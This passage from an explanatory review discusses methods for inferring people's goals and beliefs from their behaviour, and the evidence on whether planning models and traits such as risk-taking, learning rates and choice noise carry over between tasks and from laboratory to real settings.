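*Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (Kwon, Schrater and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to continuous movement. A target flashes briefly on the ground in a virtual world, and the player must steer to where it was, judging their speed from the ground's moving texture. The researchers first trained a neural network to act well under every combination of beliefs and rewards in a chosen range. They then searched for the combination that best explained a player's actions. With 500 attempts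 by a simulated player, the inferred values closely matched the true ones.

This version also dropped Wu and colleagues' assumption that the researcher sees the same evidence as the animal. Instead, the researcher considers many versions of what the player might have perceived.

In both studies, the simulated player came from the same family of models that the method searched, so the results show that the method works when its assumptions are true. Pitkow describes a harder test with an artificial neural network trained to look for food. Nobody had written beliefs into the network, but researchers inferred beliefs from its behaviour and found activity inside it that corresponded to them.

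Straub and Rothkopf's work on following a target applies the same idea to people. It estimates together how strongly people avoid the effort of moving and what they believe about the target. This is possible because the model describes the whole task with a few numbers and assumes that people act as well as possible given those numbers.

If the list omits a motive, however, the other estimates will again shift to account for its effects. An animal that opens boxes out of curiosity will seem to find the button less tiring than it does, or to believe that food appears more often. Researchers who fit motives and beliefs together therefore still need to change the rewards and check the predictions.

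## Whether a model learned in one task holds in another

If a model still predicts a player's choices after the rewards change, the researcher has good evidence about how that person plays that game. But researchers usually want to use the model to infer what the person wants in another task, which works only if the person plans the same way in both tasks.

Shah and colleagues explicitly assume that the demonstrator "plans in the same way for sufficiently similar environments". They write the policy as D(w, r), where the world w and the reward r can change from task to task but the planner D stays the same. Without this assumption, knowing the reward in some tasks would not help a researcher interpret behaviour in the others, because D could follow a completely different rule there. They call the assumption very strong. They think it is reasonable for variations of one task, but that people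 probably have different biases in different tasks because they use shortcuts specific to each.

The assumption that a model learned in one task holds in another is most plausible when only the game's reward changes. It is less plausible for a new game, and least plausible for a real task with real stakes, such as driving to work.

Most existing demonstrations involve a new reward in the same game. Ghosal et al. tested this with only seven people on one kind of grid. Shah et al. and Schwarzer et al. used simulated demonstrators programmed to plan the same way everywhere, so their experiments couldn't have shown that a model learned in one task fails in another.

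There is less evidence about new games. In the training experiment by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, the use of summed reward carried over to a new game but the use of regret didn't. None of these studies calibrated a planner in a game and then used it to infer what the same people wanted in a real task.

### Why people might plan differently

One reason a model learned in one task may not hold in another is that people take mental shortcuts in some tasks but not others. Suppose a courier carefully compares routes in a delivery game, but stopped doing so at work years ago and now always takes a familiar route that is five minutes slower than the best one. A researcher who uses the model of planning learned from the game to interpret this choice will wrongly conclude that the courier thinks something about the familiar route, perhaps the view, is worth at least five extra minutes.

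People also learn at different speeds in different tasks. When the better option keeps changing, it makes sense to give recent results more weight. *Reinforcement Learning in Patients With Mood and Anxiety Disorders vs Control Individuals*, a review that combined many studies, notes that people adjust this way even within one task. The review had to assume that estimates from different tasks were comparable, but found that every estimate depended consistently on which study it came from.

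Smith and Walker found that higher stakes can make people's choices less noisy, so a value of β from a low-stakes game may be too low for an important decision. β also depends on the units of reward. A β of 1 in a game means 1 per point, but a driver choosing between routes trades minutes against petrol. To use the same β, the researcher would have to know how many points a minute is worth to that driver, and they can't learn this from the game.

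People look further ahead in some situations than in others, for example when they have more time for a move. In games of the same family, Van Opheusden and colleagues estimated that people plan four to six moves ahead, while Collins and colleagues estimated one step. The studies used different people and different models, but the contrast suggests that planning depth depends partly on the task.

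### Foresight that changes with the situation

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, let planning depth vary from moment to moment. They trained several planners that share one reward but differ in how many steps ahead they add it up. Beyond that number of steps, each planner relies on a learned estimate of what the future is worth. Another part of the model, the router, looks at the current situation and decides how much weight to give each planner:

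probability of an action = Σ (weight on depth h in this situation) × (probability that the depth-h planner takes the action)

For example, suppose a pedestrian is standing near a car. If the router puts a weight of 0.7 on a planner that waits 90% of the time and 0.3 on one that waits 40% of the time, the model predicts that the person will wait 75% of the time.

The method learns the reward by training a program to tell people's actions from the planners' actions. At the same time, the planners learn to earn that reward, which makes them harder to tell from people. The method then freezes the planners and fits the router to people's choices.

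Kim and colleagues used two sets of data from simulated roads. In one, 52 people crossed a street on foot and scored points for making progress and finishing early, with penalties for collisions. In the other, 47 people overtook cars on a three-lane highway and earned points more quickly the faster they drove. The researchers held back 8 of the 40 street layouts and 4 of the 22 traffic scenarios for testing. The table shows how often people took the action that each model predicted was most likely.

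| Model | Crossing the street | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard planner with no limit on depth | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One fixed depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Mix of depths that stays the same throughout each episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Mix of depths that changes with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Direct imitation, with no reward or planner | 68.9% | 79.4% |
| Simple rule based on time to collision | 48.5% | 79.4% |

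Letting depth change with the situation improved accuracy by 3.7 and 6.4 percentage points over one fixed depth. The model that kept its mix of depths constant within each episode had the same number of adjustable values and did worse, so the extra planners alone don't explain the improvement. But direct imitation predicted people's actions better than the planning model in both tasks, and on the highway a simple rule that learned no reward did too, so the reason to use the planning model has to be what it reveals about people.

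It's less clear that the router measures foresight, because the planners may differ in other ways that happen to suit particular situations. Kim and colleagues call the inferred depth a proxy and suggest testing it by putting people under time pressure, which should make them plan less far ahead. They also inferred the reward instead of using the points, so an error in that inference could affect the inferred depth.

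When a vehicle was close, the model put more weight on shallow planners in the crossing task but on deep planners in the highway task. A researcher who concluded from the crossing task that danger shortens people's foresight would therefore make the wrong prediction about drivers. This comparison is tentative because different people did the two tasks and the highway estimates of how planning depth shifted agreed only weakly between training runs (0.17 to 0.28).

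Some evidence suggests that the estimates reflect lasting differences between people. On the highway, drivers whose depth changed more near other cars also described themselves as more impulsive in their actions (a correlation of 0.42 after controlling for their scores, p = 0.003). The corresponding correlation for pedestrians was weaker (−0.25, p = 0.08), and its sign was reversed because danger shifted depth in the opposite direction.

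### Do people's traits carry over?

Even if everyone plans differently in different tasks, someone who is more cautious than most people in one task might also be more cautious than most in another. If so, a researcher could estimate how people in general change between the tasks and adjust each person's model by the same amount.

#### Attitudes to risk

Frey, Pedroni and colleagues tested this for risk-taking in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (2017). In Basel and Berlin, 1,507 adults each spent a day completing 39 measures. The measures were 22 scores from questionnaires about attitudes to risk, 9 from tasks such as choosing between lotteries or pumping up a virtual balloon, and 8 from questions about real habits such as smoking and gambling.

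| Measures compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| One attitude score with another | 0.20 |
| One habit score with another | 0.18 |
| One task with another | 0.08 |
| Attitude scores with habit scores | 0.13 |
| Tasks with habit scores | 0.03 |

A correlation of 0.08 means that people's behaviour in one task accounts for less than 1% of the variation in their behaviour in another. When Frey and colleagues ranked people from most to least risk-taking in each task, the rankings were almost as inconsistent across tasks as random ones.

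Measurement error explains only part of this. When 109 people repeated the measures six months later, their first and second results on the same task had an average correlation of 0.46, compared with 0.68 for the attitude scores. Dividing the correlation between tasks, 0.08, by 0.46 gives only about 0.17, a rough estimate of what it would be with perfect measurements. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, which covers 358 measures of risk preference, also found that behavioural tasks were much less stable over time than questionnaires.

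Frey and colleagues found a general tendency to take risks that was very stable over six months (0.85), but it appeared in the questionnaires and explained almost nothing about how people behaved in the tasks. The tasks that had something in common were choices between lotteries with stated odds. This gives some support for assuming that a person behaves consistently across similar tasks, but is a reason for caution when the tasks are less similar.

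Weak motivation could have contributed to the low correlations. Frey and colleagues suggest that the usual small payments may not have engaged people. If so, the tasks partly measured different private motives, such as boredom with the balloon task and curiosity about the lotteries. Larger payments might then reveal more consistent attitudes to risk.

#### Learning rates and noise

In *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022) asked whether people learn the same way in different tasks. They gave 291 people aged 8 to 30 three learning tasks in one session. In the first, participants learned which of two flowers each of four butterflies preferred, but the feedback was wrong 30% of the time. In the second, they looked for gold coins in two boxes, and the better box switched without warning. In the third, they learned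 which of three buttons to press for each picture, and the feedback was always right.

The models for all three tasks include a learning rate α, which determines how far a result changes someone's expectation:

new expectation = old expectation + α × (result − old expectation)

The average learning rate after a reward was 0.22 for the butterflies, 0.77 for the boxes and 0.07 for the pictures. If someone thinks an option has a 50% chance of giving a reward and then gets one, their expectation rises to 89% with the rate from the boxes but only to 54% with the rate from the pictures. These estimates depended more on the task than on the person. Some of the gap may come from the models, since the one for the pictures had a separate component for working memory that could account for fast learning.

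Comparisons between people were more encouraging for some estimates. The table shows how well an estimate from one task predicted the same estimate in another after adjusting for age, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is none.

| Estimate | Butterflies and boxes | Butterflies and pictures | Boxes and pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in choices | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Learning rate after a reward | 0.13 | 0.23 | −0.07 |
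| Learning rate after no reward | Not estimated | Not estimated | −0.12 |
| Forgetting | Not estimated | 0.10 | Not estimated |

The four largest values were statistically significant. All four involved the butterfly task, which had more in common with each of the other two tasks than those two had with each other.

To find out how much of the inconsistency came from imperfect measurement, Eckstein and colleagues simulated people who used the same settings in every task and analysed them in the same way as the real participants. For most of the estimates, the real participants were significantly less consistent than the simulated ones, so their settings had changed between tasks.

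Many of the changes were sensible. In the picture task, an unrewarded choice was always wrong, so people did better if they learned a lot from it. In the box task, even the better box was empty a quarter of the time, so people did better if they didn't react too strongly to one empty box. Someone who followed the same rule in both tasks, learning from failure only when it is informative, could end up with opposite settings. A researcher might therefore do better to model how people choose their settings than to carry the settings over from one task to the other.

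Noise carried over best, which is encouraging for the simplest known-reward method because it fits only β. But noise may partly measure how engaged people were. The biggest difference between participants across all three tasks, accounting for 25% of the variation in their behaviour and estimates, was between those who responded quickly and accurately and those who missed trials and made mistakes. Noise measured in the laboratory may therefore be a poor guide to behaviour in traffic, where someone who was bored by three games in a row may be very careful.

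#### Predicting one person's choices across tasks

Asano and colleagues used each person's full record of choices instead of a few estimates. Their 12 tasks fell into four categories: learning from rewards, weighing risks and delays, finding patterns, and dealing with other people. Each participant did all three tasks in two of the categories.

The researchers started with a language model they had already trained on choices from many other psychology experiments. They gave it a description of one task, a person's choices in that task, and a description of a second task, and trained it to predict the same person's choices in the second. They called the resulting model Cross-Centaur and tested it on people whose data they hadn't used in training.

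It predicted choices better than the model Asano and colleagues had started with, but it might only have learned how people in general behave in these tasks. To test whether it used information about the individual, they replaced the person's earlier choices with someone else's, or left them out. The table converts their results into the typical probability the model gave to what people actually chose.

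| Type of task predicted | With the person's own earlier choices | With someone else's | With none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from rewards | 46.1% | 45.0% | 44.5% |
| Weighing risks and delays | 45.4% | 42.4% | 41.1% |
| Finding patterns | 45.8% | 45.6% | 44.7% |
| Dealing with other people | 34.5% | 32.7% | 32.5% |

Some information about the individual did carry over, most clearly for risks and delays, but it added at most 3 percentage points. The test may understate how much two tasks have in common, because the model also received the person's previous choices in the second task as it went along. Those choices would soon provide much of what could be learned from the first task.

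Cross-Centaur improved less on tasks left out of its training. It predicted choices better than the original model in nine of the twelve tasks and worse in three, mostly by small amounts. This is the more relevant comparison for a researcher with a new task.

These results don't show that people plan the same way from one task to another. The model predicts choices without separating what people want from how they plan, so its predictions could reflect a consistent taste for fairness or a habit of clicking carelessly.

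### From the laboratory to the outside world

Economists have argued for decades about whether laboratory results apply elsewhere. Vernon Smith argued that they do wherever similar conditions hold, a principle he called parallelism. That makes it important to know which conditions differ.

Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?*, listed several. People in a laboratory know that a researcher is watching them, they have volunteered, the stakes are usually small, and the context is unfamiliar. They write a person's total satisfaction from an action a as

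U = M(a, v, n, s) + W(a, v)

where W is the value of the money and M is the moral cost or benefit. The stakes v affect both, while social norms n and scrutiny s affect only M. People should therefore behave more generously when someone is watching, and usually more selfishly when a lot of money is at stake.

Some of their best evidence comes from studies of the same people in both settings. In a laboratory, sports card dealers chose to give better cards to buyers who offered more money, though they didn't have to. List then sent buyers to dealers at a card show, where the dealers didn't know about the experiment. Dealers who didn't expect to see the buyer again, or who thought the buyer couldn't check a card's quality, gave cards that were little or no better when the buyer offered more. In a study by Matthias Benz and Stephan Meier, people who had never given to certain charities donated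 60% of their money to them in a laboratory.

Anonymity also matters within the laboratory. When people could share $10 with a stranger, 46% gave at least $3 under normal conditions, but only 16% did so when the researcher couldn't tell who had given what.

Colin Camerer defended laboratory experiments in a reply that *Generalizing from Lab Experiments* (2024) summarises. He argued that most experiments test general theories and aren't meant to imitate a particular market, and that features such as close scrutiny aren't essential to laboratory work. He added that studies that carefully matched laboratory and field conditions had not produced replicated evidence that laboratory results fail to generalise. Al-Ubaydli and List responded in *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics* that there were still too few field experiments linking the two settings to draw strong conclusions.

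Levitt and List disagree with Camerer less than this exchange suggests. They think even a biased laboratory estimate is better than none if a theory explains the bias, and they focus on games with a moral side. When a choice has none, the moral term, M, drops out of their equation and only money matters. Camerer's defence is strongest when the two settings are closely matched, which a simple grid game and a real journey are not.

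For known-reward methods, much of the evidence from Levitt and List concerns the reward people pursue. The card dealers may have planned equally well in both places but cared more about looking fair in the laboratory. A model of planning learned in the laboratory could still hold outside it, even if behaviour changed a lot, provided the researcher allowed for the change in motives. Levitt and List also mention differences that could affect planning itself. Outside the laboratory, people often have more experience with a decision and can ask friends or experts for advice.

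List (2026), in *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments*, divides the gap between a laboratory result and its counterpart in the field into four parts: who the researcher recruits, who agrees to take part, how artificial the task is, and whether people know they are being studied. Researchers can change these features in stages to find out which ones matter. They might first give the laboratory task to people from the market they want to understand, then let those people do their normal work as part of a study, and finally observe normal work without announcing a study. If the results change at one stage, they know where to look for the cause.

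### What a direct test would need

A direct test needs the same people in both tasks, and a reward in the second task that researchers can check without using the planner. This would be fairly easy with a new game. Researchers could have one group do both the street-crossing and highway tasks, fit each person's planner on one task using its known points, and then use that planner to try to infer the points in the other. They already know those points too, so after checking that people were really pursuing them, they could measure the error in the inference.

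Testing the model on a real task is harder because researchers need independent evidence of what people's goals are. Suppose they use a delivery game to fit a model of how each courier plans, then use that model and the couriers' real routes to infer how much each courier dislikes hills. They could check the inference by offering the couriers different amounts to take a hilly route, with the time and climb stated in advance. If a courier accepts 40p but refuses 30p, the inferred cost of that hill should be between 30p and 40p. It would be circular to check the inference against another estimate made from the same routes by assuming that the couriers plan well.

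The researchers should also repeat the inference with three other planners: ordinary noisy rationality, a planner calibrated on a different courier, and one fitted to the courier's real routes using the independently measured costs. The first would show whether calibration helps. If a different courier's planner works equally well, the researchers have learned something about couriers in general from the game but nothing useful about the individual. The planner fitted to real routes would show how much accuracy is lost in moving from the game to real routes, as long as the researchers test it on routes they didn't use to fit it.
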